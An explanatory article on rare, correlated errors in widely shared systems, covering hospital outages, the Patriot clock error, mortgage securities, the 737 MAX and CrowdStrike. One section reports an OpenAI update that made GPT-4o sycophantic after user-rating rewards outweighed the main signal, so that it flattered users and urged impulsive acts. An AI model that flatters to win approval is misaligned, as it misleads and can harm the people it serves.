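# Rare errors in highly reliable, widely used systems

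## What a rare error is, and why sharing a system changes its cost

Rare errors in highly reliable systems are mistakes in a specification, model or program that cause harm so seldom that testers and users tend not to notice them. The subject belongs to reliability engineering, which developed around machines such as aircraft and railways and now also covers hospital software, payment networks and AI models. How serious such a mistake is depends on how often it causes trouble and how many organisations it affects on the same day. Averages don't show how many are affected at once.

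If a thousand hospitals each run their own record system, and each system fails on one day in a thousand, then on an average day one hospital loses its records and the other 999 can take its patients. If all thousand hospitals instead share one system that fails just as often, the average is still one hospital failure a day. But now every hospital loses its records on the same day, about once every two years and nine months, and on all other days none do. Staff at any one hospital could not tell the difference from their own experience, because their records fail on one day in a thousand either way.

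### Faults, failures and rates

A *fault* is a defect in a specification, model, program or configuration. Suppose the hospital program mixes up the records of two patients who share a surname and a date of birth. The fault exists from the day a programmer writes that code, but it may have no effect for years. A *failure* occurs when the system does the wrong thing in use, as when newborn twins arrive on the ward and one gets the other's medication. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) sets out the standard terms. It calls a fault dormant until it becomes active, and reserves the word "error" for the incorrect internal state that comes between fault and failure. Many such errors never cause a failure. In everyday speech, "rare error" usually means a fault that seldom leads to a failure.

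The *failure rate* is the probability of failure per use, or the expected number of failures per hour of operation. Failing on one day in a thousand is a poor rate by safety engineering standards. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) suggest that "rarely" might mean no more than once in a million demands on the system. They put the usual requirement for critical computer-based systems at less than one failure in a billion.

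A program's failure rate depends on both its code and its *operating profile*, which is how often each kind of input occurs in real use. The rate is the average of the chances of failure on each kind of input, weighted by that kind's share of all inputs. If the program fails only on twins, a small general hospital might see one failure in a thousand days, while a large maternity hospital running the same code might see one in twenty days.

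Some faults lie outside the code. In a *specification error*, the system does what its buyers asked for, but they asked for the wrong thing or left something out. For example, a contract might require an alarm when a patient's potassium result is dangerously high, but not when a result never arrives. A program that raises no alarm about a lost blood sample then meets the contract but still fails the patient. Avižienis and colleagues count this as a failure too, because their definition covers specifications that do not adequately describe what the system is for. In a *modelling error*, the system's model of the world, its parameters or its numbers are slightly wrong, as when designers fit a dosing formula to adults and hospitals use it for infants. Careful programming removes neither kind of error, and every hospital that adopts the specification or formula also takes on its error.

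Hospitals protect themselves with *redundancy*, which means having more than one component that can do the same job, such as a second server or paper charts. Redundancy helps only to the extent that the backup works when the main system fails. Engineers use the term *correlated failure* when two or more systems fail together more often than they would by chance.

### How correlation changes the count

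Let *n* be the number of systems, *p* the probability that any one of them fails on a given day, and *r* the correlation between any two, running from 0 for systems whose failures are unrelated to 1 for systems that always fail together. The expected number of failures is *np* whatever the correlation. The variance, which measures how widely the daily count swings around that average, is

variance = np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)r]

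The formula adds up the contributions of all *n* systems. Each system contributes p(1 − p) on its own, and a further r × p(1 − p) for its pairing with each of the other n − 1. The results below are for a thousand hospitals and a failure rate of one day in a thousand.

| Correlation *r* | Chance that a second hospital is down, given that one is | Variance of the daily count | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
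| 0 | 0.1% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.01 | 1.1% | 11.0 | 3.3 |
| 1 | 100% | 999 | 31.6 |

In the middle row, a correlation of only 0.01 multiplies the variance by eleven, because each hospital is weakly linked to 999 others. An analyst comparing two hospitals over several years would almost certainly miss a correlation that small. The same arithmetic applies when lenders estimate how many borrowers will default in one year. *Bayesian estimation of probabilities of default for low default portfolios* (2011) finds that, for the same average, very low and very high counts are both more likely when defaults are correlated than when they are independent.

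The same variance can still produce very different bad days. *Correlated Binomial Models and Correlation Structures* describes one common way to model correlation, in which the failure probability itself varies at random, following a beta distribution. Under that model, with *r* at 0.01, no hospital fails on about four days in five, and ten or more fail on roughly one day in 36. (If the systems were independent, ten or more would fail on about one day in nine million.) But the same average and correlation also fit a case in which hospitals fail independently except on one day in 100,000, about once in 270 years, when all thousand fail. A planner would prepare very differently for these two cases, but couldn't use the correlation alone to tell which one applies.

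The coefficient also misleads when the systems are unequally reliable. *A Practical Guide to Simulating Correlated Binary Outcomes* (2026) gives the limits on how strongly two yes-or-no outcomes can correlate. If the main system fails one day in a thousand and its backup fails one day in ten thousand, the highest possible correlation is about 0.32. At that value, the backup fails only on days when the main system is also down, even though 0.32 looks moderate.

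In practice, *r* depends on whether users share the trigger for a fault as well as the software that contains it. If a thousand hospitals run identical copies of the program with the twin fault, the failures still scatter much as they would among separate programs, because twins arrive on different days in different places. For failures to coincide, the hospitals must also share a trigger, such as a central server, a calendar date, or an update that goes out to everyone at once.

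The outage of 19 July 2024 had such a trigger. CrowdStrike, a security company, sent a faulty update that crashed millions of Windows computers at the same time. Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025) were already probing the internet connections of US hospitals for a separate project. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* reports that they detected disruptions at 759 of the 2,232 hospitals with data, or 34%. One measure tracked the interfaces through which hospitals exchange patient records, and its count of outages rose from an average of 6 a day over the previous two weeks to 128 on the day of the update. The correlation among disruptions at these hospitals was therefore well above zero that day, but well below one.

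### Why simultaneous failures do more harm

Harm seems to grow faster than the number of failures, because the means of coping run out. This is why *r* matters. If harm simply added up, a thousand hospital failures would do as much harm spread over a thousand days as they would in a single day, and *r* would not matter much in the long run.

Spare capacity is the plainest case. In May 2021 ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until someone pays, disabled four hospitals in San Diego County that handled about a quarter of the region's inpatient discharges. Dameff, Tully and colleagues (2023), in *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US*, looked at two emergency departments in a neighbouring hospital group. Between the four weeks before the attack and the four weeks of disruption, ambulance arrivals there rose from 1,741 to 2,354,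 and the number of patients who left without being seen went from 158 to 360. Stroke alerts rose from 59 to 103, yet stroke patients waited no longer for a scan. Daily visits stayed above their old level even after the attack ended, so some of the increase probably had other causes. Still, the neighbours absorbed most of what came to them, under strain. Had every hospital in the county gone down, the ambulances would have had nowhere to go. (The cause here was an attack, but spare beds run out in the same way whether a criminal or a programmer took the computers down.)

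Substitutes can run out too, and one that works well for a single hospital, such as type O blood, can work badly when many hospitals need it at once. When ransomware disrupted OneBlood, a large blood supplier in the south-eastern United States, in 2024, 20 other blood centres sent about 3,700 units of red cells (Ramsey and Berry, 2025, *An interorganizational task force for disasters affecting US blood supply*). Most of the more than 50 community blood centres that collect blood in the United States were working normally. In London, several hospital trusts relied on one laboratory company, Synnovis, and an attack on it the same year left all of them unable to match blood to patients. According to NHS England's *Latest media statement on Synnovis cyber-attack*, they had to fall back on type O, which is safe for everyone, and this contributed to a national shortage of it. Cyprus Mail's *UK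 hospitals face unprecedented blood shortage after cyber attack* (2024) put the extra demand for O negative at 1.7 days' worth. By 25 July, only 1.6 days' worth remained in national stocks. NHS Blood and Transplant also blamed unfilled donor appointments for the shortage in *NHS calls national blood shortage amber alert* (2024).

Repair staff are the other scarce resource. In the CrowdStrike outage, someone had to go to each affected computer because it couldn't be repaired over the internet. A technician who can restore fifty computers in an afternoon is enough when one hospital has fifty broken computers, but not when hospitals across a region do. About 58% of the affected hospital services that Tully and colleagues tracked were back within six hours, and about 8% stayed down for more than two days.

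Some evidence suggests that a failure shared by many systems need not be disastrous. The WannaCry ransomware infected more than 80 hospitals of the UK's National Health Service in 2017. *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS* found 6% fewer admissions and 13,500 cancelled appointments at the infected hospitals, but no difference in mortality. Researchers happened to find a way to stop the attack on the day it began, and the length of an outage probably matters as much as the number of systems affected.

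The effect of sharing a system on average harm depends on how harm grows with the number of hospitals down. As a rough illustration, suppose harm rises with the square of that number, so that ten failures on one day do a hundred times the harm of one. Nobody has measured the true curve, but the square makes the calculation easy because average harm then equals the variance of the daily count plus the square of its average. For the thousand hospitals, average harm is about 2 units a day when *r* is 0, about 12 when *r* is 0.01, and 1,000 when *r* is 1. Bloomfield and Rushby note that engineers usually treat risk as severity multiplied by frequency, take severity as fixed, and work on the frequency. Sharing a system raises the severity without changing how often each hospital fails.

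### How reliability raises exposure

The expected number of failures is the failure rate multiplied by the number of uses. If a system fails once in a million uses and people use it a billion times a day, it will fail about a thousand times a day. A tester who tried it 100,000 times before release would have about a 90% chance of seeing no failures. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI systems that generate text are now used so much that outputs their developers never observed are likely to become prominent after release.

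That sum holds regardless of correlation, whether the thousand failures are spread evenly through the day or all happen at noon. But the number of uses can change, because people use a system more when it seldom fails. If the failure rate falls to a tenth of what it was and use then grows a hundredfold, there will be ten times as many failures as before.

The new uses also tend to matter more. Google found this with Chubby, an internal service that helps its other programs coordinate. Worldwide outages of Chubby were so rare that engineers built other services on the assumption that it would never go down, and when it did, those services stopped working too. Google responded by taking Chubby down on purpose from time to time. *Service Level Objectives*, a chapter of Google's handbook on running large services, warns that users build on the performance they get, whatever the provider has promised.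 Engineers at Google Cloud describe the same habit among outside customers, who find an outage of a few hours a serious problem after six months without interruption. Avižienis and colleagues define trust as "accepted dependence", and by that definition a long record without failures increases both trust and the size of the eventual loss.

People also stop maintaining the alternatives to a system that rarely fails. A hospital that has gone three years without a records outage may no longer have its paper forms in order or its nurses in practice, as it would if the records went down every month. Tully and colleagues remark that hospitals are often underprepared for the manual procedures they fall back on.

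Elga and Oppenheimer (2018), in *The Policy Consequences of Cascade Blindness*, tested how people respond to a record with few failures. They asked volunteers to run power plants in ten cities for profit, choosing how much capacity to pay for in each of 15 rounds. Half the players had independent plants, while the rest had linked plants. When a linked plant crashed, 20% of its demand passed to the plants still running, which could then crash in turn. Players with linked plants saw far fewer isolated crashes, reduced their safety margins, and lost all ten plants at once 73 times, compared with twice among players with independent plants.

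In a follow-up experiment, players with linked plants earned an average of about $206,000, while players with unlinked plants averaged $629,000. It is hard to blame the linking itself, because the best possible play would have earned an estimated $830,000 with either kind of plant, and the gap nearly closed when the screen showed the likely spread of profits for each choice. The players were paid volunteers in an online game, and a failure that spreads from plant to plant differs from one that starts everywhere at once, but in both cases people are tempted to cut safety margins during a quiet spell.

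### The case for sharing one system

A *monoculture*, in which many organisations rely on the same system or on systems that behave alike, only partly deserves its bad reputation. For faults with local triggers, sharing a system is almost entirely beneficial. In the example of the twins, suppose each hospital meets the problem on one day in a thousand. If a thousand hospitals run separately built programs, each with some such fault of its own, then each hospital takes nearly three years on average to discover its fault, and a thousand teams repair a thousand defects. If they all run one program, some hospital meets the fault within a day or two and reports it, and a single repair protects the other 999 before most of them have had any trouble. The hospitals can also pool their testing budgets. None of this helps with a fault whose trigger reaches every hospital on the same day, because all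 the reports arrive together.

*The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (Schneier, 2010) lists weaknesses in the argument against Microsoft's dominance that Schneier himself had made seven years earlier. Computers that run the same software still differ in their settings, networks and protective tools, which is why the Storm worm, a virulent piece of malware, reached only 1 to 10 million of more than a billion possible victims. Diversity also requires money and expertise, and one operating system locked down by experts is safer than two run by less expert staff. Schneier adds that "two is little better than one" because two systems provide very little diversity.

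In the hospital example, two suppliers with 500 hospitals each would cut the average harm under the square rule from 1,000 units a day to about 500 if their systems failed independently, and ten suppliers would cut it to about 100. But independence is a generous assumption. A column in Communications of the ACM observes that programmers often overlook the same situations, so separately written programs fail on the same cases. It also reports that many experienced managers insist on a single system because systems that are "almost alike" often fail to work together. Hospitals that cannot read each other's records, for example, have a problem every day.

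In *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context*, Birman and Schneider (2009) favour a compromise in which everyone runs the same system but software automatically varies the copies. This is a sensible defence against attackers, since an attack that depends on the internal layout of one copy may not work on another. It does little about a specification error, because every copy still carries out the same mistaken instruction.

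If harm merely adds up, moving to a shared system is justified as long as it fails less often than one day in a thousand. If harm grows with the square, the thousand separate systems cause an average of 2 units of harm a day, while the shared one causes a million units on the day it fails. The shared system must then fail no more than once in 500,000 days, a five-hundredfold improvement. Most real cases presumably lie in between, depending on what the system does. Rosenzweig (2021), in *The Cyber Monoculture Risk*, thinks the risk is manageable for most systems but not for government systems, where he regards it as a matter of national security.

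Individual buyers have little reason to consider how many others use the same system. *Individual versus systemic risk and the Regulator's Dilemma* examines the equivalent problem in banking, where the assets each bank would hold for its own safety differ from the spread of assets across banks that best protects the system from multiple failures. Similarly, a hospital choosing a record system compares price and failure rate. If the popular product fails one day in two thousand and a rival fails one day in a thousand, the popular product is the better buy for that hospital, however many others already use it.

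## How small mistakes enter specifications and models

A buyer who compares two products by their failure rates assumes that future use will resemble past use. Small mistakes often stay harmless until the way a product is used changes. The makers of each of the four systems below had some reason to think it sound. But one system's clock ran about one part in a million slow, another system relied on default estimates that were too low, a third depended on a wrong guess about how quickly pilots react, and the fourth had learned from misleading feedback.

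### A number: the Patriot battery at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, a Patriot air defence battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to track an Iraqi Scud missile, which hit a US Army barracks and killed 28 soldiers. In *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), the General Accounting Office, which audits the US government for Congress, traced the failure to the battery's clock. The computer counted time in whole tenths of a second and had to convert the count before it could predict where a missile would be next. Its registers, which hold numbers during a calculation, had room for only 24 binary digits.

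The conversion meant multiplying by one tenth, which has no exact binary form, much as one third has no exact decimal form. In binary, one tenth is

0.0001 1001 1001 1001 1001 1001 1001 …

with 1001 repeating forever. Skeel, in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile*, showed that GAO's figures fit a computer that kept the first 23 digits after the point and dropped the rest. The dropped digits form the same pattern as one tenth itself, moved 20 places to the right, so each tick of the clock lost

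0.1 × 2⁻²⁰ ≈ 0.000000095 seconds

A hundred hours contain 3.6 million ticks, so the total error is 0.3433 seconds, which matches GAO's figure. GAO puts a Scud's speed at about 3,750 miles an hour, or 1,676 metres a second, so the missile would travel about 575 metres in that time. GAO's table gives 687 metres, which implies a speed closer to 2,000 metres a second.

Either distance was far too large for the radar to track a Scud. The radar searched for its target within a limited area, called the range gate, and lost a Scud once that area had shifted by 50%. Israeli crews had measured a 20% shift after eight hours, so the shift would reach 50% after about 20 hours. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours.

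The rounding error alone would not explain the miss, as Skeel noticed. Tracking depends on the time between two radar pulses, and if both readings are slow by one part in a million, nearly all of the error disappears when the computer subtracts one from the other. For pulses one second apart, the remaining error would misplace a Scud by less than two millimetres. Skeel learned from informants he does not name that programmers had added a more accurate time conversion when they adapted the 20-year-old software to faster targets. About half a dozen places in the program needed it, and the programmers missed some of them. The computer then subtracted a slow time from an accurate one, which left the whole accumulated error in the answer. GAO does not mention this partial repair.

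Even this error would have stayed small if the Patriot had been used as intended. The Army had designed the system for Europe, where crews would move it every few hours and fire at aircraft flying at up to about 1,500 miles an hour. The Scud flew two and a half times as fast, and the battery had been running 25 times as long as a four-hour stay. Together, these differences made the error in metres more than sixty times larger.

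Restarting the system took 60 to 90 seconds and set the clock back to zero, so crews could have avoided the problem had they known about it. American commanders had decided against using data recorders because they feared the recorders might shut the system down, so the Army learned of the drift from Israeli data, two weeks before the attack. Officials assumed that other crews did not run their systems for eight hours at a time. They corrected the software anyway, and on 21 February they warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long that was. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack. Earlier delivery might not have saved the barracks, since Skeel mentions serious doubts about whether Patriots could hit Scuds at all.

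### An estimate: mortgage securities before 2008

In the years before 2008, banks turned risky mortgages into securities that rating agencies considered almost free of risk. They gathered the loans into a pool and sold claims on it in layers, called tranches. The junior tranche takes the first losses, and the senior tranche loses money only after the tranches below it have nothing left. Coval, Jurek and Stafford (2009), in *The Economics of Structured Finance*, introduce the method with a pool of two bonds, each with a chance *p* of default. The senior tranche fails only if both bonds default. If *r* is the correlation between their defaults, the chance of that is

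p² + r × p(1 − p)

With *p* at 10%, the senior tranche has a 1% chance of failing when *r* is 0 and a 10% chance when *r* is 1. A correlation of only 0.1 raises the chance from 1% to 1.9%, so an analyst who assumed independence would estimate about half the true risk. The tranche structure also magnifies errors in *p*. If the true figure is 12%, each bond is 20% riskier than the analyst thinks, but the senior tranche (with *r* at 0) is 44% riskier. In a pool of three bonds, where the top tranche fails only if all three default, that tranche is 73% riskier.

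Coval and colleagues then simulated larger pools of 100 bonds. Each bond had a 5% chance of defaulting within five years, and lost half its value if it did. The junior tranche absorbed losses up to 6% of the pool, a middle tranche absorbed the next 6%, and the senior tranche absorbed the rest. Finally, they combined the middle tranches from 40 such pools and divided the new pool into tranches the same way. Banks did a lot of this repackaging. Other structured securities backed 2.6% of these products by value in 1998 and 55% by 2006.

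The table shows the ratings that two of the simulated tranches would receive. AAA is the highest rating, and anything below the BBB range counts as speculative.

| Assumption | Senior tranche of an original pool | Middle tranche of the repackaged pool |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline (5% chance of default, correlation setting 0.20) | AAA | AAA |
| Chance of default 7.5% | AAA | BBB range |
| Chance of default 10% | A range | Below the scale |
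| Correlation setting 0.40 | A range | B range |
| Correlation setting 0.60 | BBB range | C |

(In models of this kind, the correlation setting applies to hidden variables that decide which bonds default, so it is not on the same scale as *r*.)

Fitch, a rating agency, put the historical chance of default over ten years at 0.19% for AAA bonds and between 3.1% and 7.3% for bonds in the BBB range. Raising each bond's risk by half moved the repackaged AAA tranche to the BBB range, making it at least sixteen times as likely to default by these figures. Doubling the correlation setting moved it to the B range, where Fitch's default rates start at about 23%, more than a hundred times the AAA rate.

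The repackaged tranche is so sensitive because combining pools protects only against bad luck that differs from one pool to the next. Under the baseline assumptions, each of the 40 middle tranches had about a 2% chance of losing money, so on average fewer than one would. The repackaged tranche was safe until losses reached the equivalent of 2.4 whole tranches. But if analysts have underestimated the risk of every bond, all 40 pools do worse than expected at the same time. The original senior tranches were much less sensitive. When each bond's chance of default doubled to 10%, their expected payoff fell by only 0.01%, even though their rating dropped.

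The errors in the real estimates stayed hidden for years because the economy was growing and few borrowers defaulted. Analysts also had little history to work from, since large-scale lending to people with poor credit records, known as subprime borrowers, was new. Coval and colleagues quote an investor's account of a call with Fitch in March 2007. Fitch's staff said that their model assumed house prices would keep rising by a few per cent a year, as they had for 50 years, and that it would break down completely if prices fell by 1% to 2% for an extended period. Falling prices affect many borrowers at once, so they raise both the chance of default and the correlation between defaults. In 2007 Moody's, another agency, downgraded 14% of the AAA tranches it had rated in repackaged pools of mortgages and other consumer debt.

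The simulation does not represent any particular market, and some of the real errors were neither small nor innocent. Issuers paid the agencies for their ratings, and one analyst wrote of a deal that "it could be structured by cows and we would rate it." Moody's also admitted that it had given AAA ratings to billions of dollars of securities because of an ordinary software bug. Still, the simulation shows that honest analysts could have gone badly wrong using estimates good enough to rate a single bond.

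Coval and colleagues recommend treating such estimates as uncertain. In the two-bond pool, suppose *p* is equally likely to be 5% or 15%. The average is still 10%, but the senior tranche fails 1.25% of the time instead of 1%, even if the bonds are otherwise independent. Uncertainty about a shared estimate has the same effect as a small correlation. If the rating agencies had allowed for it, they would have given far fewer AAA ratings, which is presumably one reason they did not.

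### An assumption: the Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and they tend to push its nose up at a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air). Boeing countered this with a software function called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which tilts the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to bring the nose down. In the original design, MCAS activated only when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps retracted and a sensor showed a high angle of attack.

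The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used one at a time, alternating from flight to flight. If that sensor wrongly showed a steep angle, the software pushed the nose down, as its designers had specified. On 29 October 2018, the left sensor on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta read about 20 degrees higher than the right. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes before the aircraft hit the sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed after its left sensor read 59 degrees higher than the right, killing 157 people.

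Boeing rated unintended activation of MCAS as a "major" hazard, less severe than "hazardous" or "catastrophic", because it assumed that pilots would quickly recognise a runaway stabiliser and switch it off. That rating did not require a second sensor. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, puts the assumed response time at four seconds. It also describes simulator tests in 2012 in which one pilot reacted in about four seconds, while another took more than ten and found the result catastrophic. Boeing repeated this finding in six internal documents, but could find no record of sharing them with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator.

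The simulator tests were also too easy. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, Boeing made the stabiliser move without simulating the sensor failure that might cause it to. A real failure also makes the control column shake to warn of a stall, and sets off alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagree, so the accident crews had several problems to diagnose while the test pilots had only one. Neither accident crew responded as Boeing had assumed, nor did the crew of the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, who met the same false reading but landed safely.

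Boeing's assumption came from FAA guidance, and a review by aviation authorities found no studies to support the response times in that guidance. DW reported that Indonesian investigators concluded Boeing's assumptions were incorrect, although they were consistent with industry guidelines. Boeing told the NTSB that it uses the same assumptions for all its models, and the NTSB was concerned that other manufacturers might have relied on them too. The same specification error can therefore occur in aircraft that share no software.

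A late change made the assumption more dangerous. Boeing originally allowed MCAS to move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees, and only at high speeds. In March 2016 it raised the limit to 2.5 degrees and extended the function to low speeds. After pilots tried the new version in a simulator, Boeing kept the "major" rating but did not redo its analysis of what would happen if components such as the sensors failed. It also judged that repeated activations would be no worse than one. Investigators later found in a simulator that after two activations, if the pilot did not counter them, the control column became too heavy to move. An earlier version of MCAS, on a military tanker, used at least two sensors and could act only once each time it was triggered.

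Almost every 737 MAX flight was uneventful, because MCAS had no effect unless a sensor failed or the aircraft really was at a steep angle. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that without a correction to MCAS, a fleet of 4,800 aircraft could have more than 15 fatal crashes over its 30-year life. If every aircraft flew for all 30 years, that would be about one crash per 9,600 aircraft-years. At that rate, an airline with 100 of the aircraft would expect a crash about once every 96 years, while the full fleet would have one every two years.

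Even that estimate assumed that only one pilot in a hundred would fail to respond properly. Three flights are too few to measure a rate, especially since investigators studied them because of the crashes, but two crashes in three flights are hard to reconcile with one failure in a hundred. The design was one of several causes. Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019) notes that Indonesia's final report lists nine contributing factors, and DW adds that maintenance staff had calibrated a sensor improperly and that Lion Air should have grounded the aircraft after faults on earlier flights.

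### A training signal: the GPT-4o update

In late April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, the model behind its chatbot ChatGPT, too agreeable. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, several reward signals score them for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This was sensible because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been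 limiting flattery.

A small change in weighting can change which answer training favours. Suppose a flattering answer scores one point lower than a frank one on the main signal but three points higher with users. The frank answer wins by 0.2 points if user ratings make up 20% of the total score, but the flattering answer wins by 0.2 points if they make up 30%. Training then favours flattery wherever the same trade-off occurs.

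Before release, the update did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, which cover mathematics, coding and general usefulness as well as behaviour. The small group of users who tried it also seemed to like it. Their response was weaker evidence than it looked, because OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and a model that had learned to earn those ratings would do well. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy, which no test before release measured directly. OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable results than to the testers' impressions, and released the update.

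The ratings also came too early to capture some of the harm. A user can judge at once whether an answer is pleasant, but may learn only weeks later that it was bad advice. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on OpenAI's community forum, quotes the company's first statement, in which OpenAI admits focusing too much on short-term feedback and not fully accounting for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

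OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it had seen enough to change the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. Its account doesn't include a figure for how often the model did harm, and most of the excess was probably just annoying. But OpenAI said in its first statement, reproduced by Longterm Wiki, that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. At that scale, harmful answers to only one user in 10,000 would reach 50,000 people in a week.

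### Written and learned specifications

Reviewers can read and question a written specification or program. In December 2015 a Boeing engineer asked colleagues whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. GAO's staff could read the machine instructions that made the Patriot's clock inaccurate. Neither kind of review would have found the flattery in GPT-4o, because no line in a document or program specified it.

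In *Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Kroll and Berzins (2022) describe two checks that engineers make on conventional software. Verification compares the system with its specification, and validation compares the specification with what people need. In a machine learning system, the choice of training data and training objective takes the place of a specification, so Kroll and Berzins ask what engineers should check the system against.

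Omissions are harder to see in data than in a document. The hospital contract in the previous section required an alarm for a dangerous potassium result but not for a missing one, and a careful reader might have noticed. Suppose a hospital instead trains a model on 100,000 past results, all of which arrived. The data has the same gap, but there are no written requirements for anyone to check. When a result does go missing, the model will still produce some output by extending patterns from its training data, so its users may not realise that the data contained no such case.

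AI developers can still write down how they want a model to behave. OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document that does this, already discouraged sycophancy, so checking it for omissions would not have revealed the problem. OpenAI also considers whether answers follow the Model Spec when it designs its rewards, but this is one consideration among several, and the combined rewards favoured sycophancy. For a model like this, developers have to review the document and also check that both the rewards and the model's behaviour match it.

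One partial solution is to write a specification for the limits of the model's behaviour and leave the rest to training. A hospital could let a model recommend doses but have a conventional program reject anything above a fixed maximum. Kroll and Berzins think that such limits can support strong claims about safety, but warn that the claims rest on assumptions that are difficult to validate. The maximum dose for an adult would not protect an infant. It is also hard to define an equivalent limit for flattery, which depends on who is asking and why. OpenAI responded by adding tests for sycophancy and treating behavioural problems as reasons to block a release. Those tests act as a kind of specification and, like other specifications, cover only what someone has thought to include.

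Written specifications help only modestly, however. They make omissions possible to find, but people still have to look for them and act on what they find. Programmers working separately from the same document have made the same geometric mistake. Boeing did not change its design after the engineer asked about the single sensor, and after the first crash both Boeing and the FAA concluded that the company had complied with the regulations.

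Written instructions have a clearer advantage in repairs. Once programmers understood the Patriot's clock, they could correct the calculation and leave the rest of the system alone. Engineers can do the same with ordinary program faults in AI products, such as those that degraded the answers of Anthropic's Claude models in 2025. With GPT-4o, OpenAI could say only that each of several changes "may have played a part", and it withdrew the whole update, including the parts that were probably improvements.

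## How one error spreads through the systems that depend on it

ChatGPT's users all used the same model on OpenAI's servers, so the flattery in the GPT-4o update reached all of them at once, and OpenAI could withdraw the update in about a day. Errors also spread less directly, and a repair that stops one kind of spread may not stop another.

When many systems rely on the same faulty part, they have a shared component. In a cascade, one system's failure overloads or misinforms the next, which may have no fault of its own. Inheritance occurs when developers build a new product on an older one and keep its defects. In a synchronised response, many organisations make the same kind of change at the same time, often for a good reason, and some of the changes go wrong. An outsider would probably see something like this:

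| Route | Timing of the failures | Symptoms |
|---|---|---|
| Shared component | Almost together, once something triggers the fault everywhere | The same in every system that uses the component |
| Cascade | One after another, from a single starting point | Often different from system to system |
| Inheritance | Scattered over months | The same mistake in products with different names |
| Synchronised response | Bunched within days or weeks | Different technical causes, each following a recent change |

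Real incidents often combine two or more of these.

### A shared component: the CrowdStrike update

CrowdStrike's customers install a program called a sensor on each computer to watch for signs of an attack. Part of it runs inside the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, where a serious mistake crashes the whole computer. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) describes two ways the company updates the sensor. New versions of the program go through long testing and a certification scheme for Windows software. Between versions, the company sends out small files of attack patterns, which it classes as data rather than code, so that the sensor can recognise new kinds of attack quickly.

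In February 2024, version 7.11 of the sensor added a way to detect attacks that abuse the channels Windows programs use to exchange messages. A definitions file listed 21 pieces of information that a pattern for detecting these attacks could examine, but the sensor's code supplied only 20.

The mismatch did no harm for five months. Every pattern had a wildcard, which matches any value, in the 21st field, so the sensor never had to read that field. CrowdStrike's 12 automated test cases all used the wildcard, and so did the first patterns it sent to customers. A separate stress test used a pattern that matched any possible value.

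On 19 July CrowdStrike sent out two more patterns, one of which required a particular value in the 21st field. Its engineers wrote their patterns in a tool based on the definitions file, which allowed 21 fields. A program called the Content Validator had checked both new patterns against the same file and passed them. It could catch a pattern that departed from the file, but not a disagreement between the file and the sensor. Running the new patterns on a real sensor would have exposed the problem, but CrowdStrike had done that only with the first pattern of this type.

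On customers' computers, the sensor held a list of 20 memory addresses, one for each input. When Windows next reported a message between programs, the sensor tried to read a 21st address and instead read data past the end of the list. It tried to use that data as an address, but the address was invalid, so Windows crashed. Because the sensor loads early when a computer starts, restarting often led straight to another crash.

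Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that a faulty CrowdStrike update affected 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1% of the total. The damage was disproportionately large because CrowdStrike's customers included many hospitals and other organisations that run critical services.

By 29 July about 99% of the sensors were back online. CrowdStrike changed its tools to compare the two field counts whenever it builds a new version, and stopped the sensor from reading past the end of the list. Either change would have prevented the crashes. The company also began releasing its pattern files in stages, which would have limited the number of computers affected.

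Two critical flaws in PHP that came to light in October 2026 were much more widely shared, because an estimated 70% of websites use the programming language. According to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026), security researchers reported the flaws after audits with OpenAI and Google models, and emergency fixes came out on 21 October. Word of the flaws had leaked early. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) reports that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites. By 26 October attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable, but SC Media UK had seen no reports of mass attacks.

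The PHP fault, shared by most of the web, seems to have done less damage in its first days than the CrowdStrike fault, which was on fewer than 1% of Windows machines. CrowdStrike sent the trigger to its customers all at once, whereas attackers would have had to send the PHP trigger to each site separately. Automated tools could have done that quickly, but website owners had at least some time to install the fix.

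### Cascades at Microsoft and the FAA

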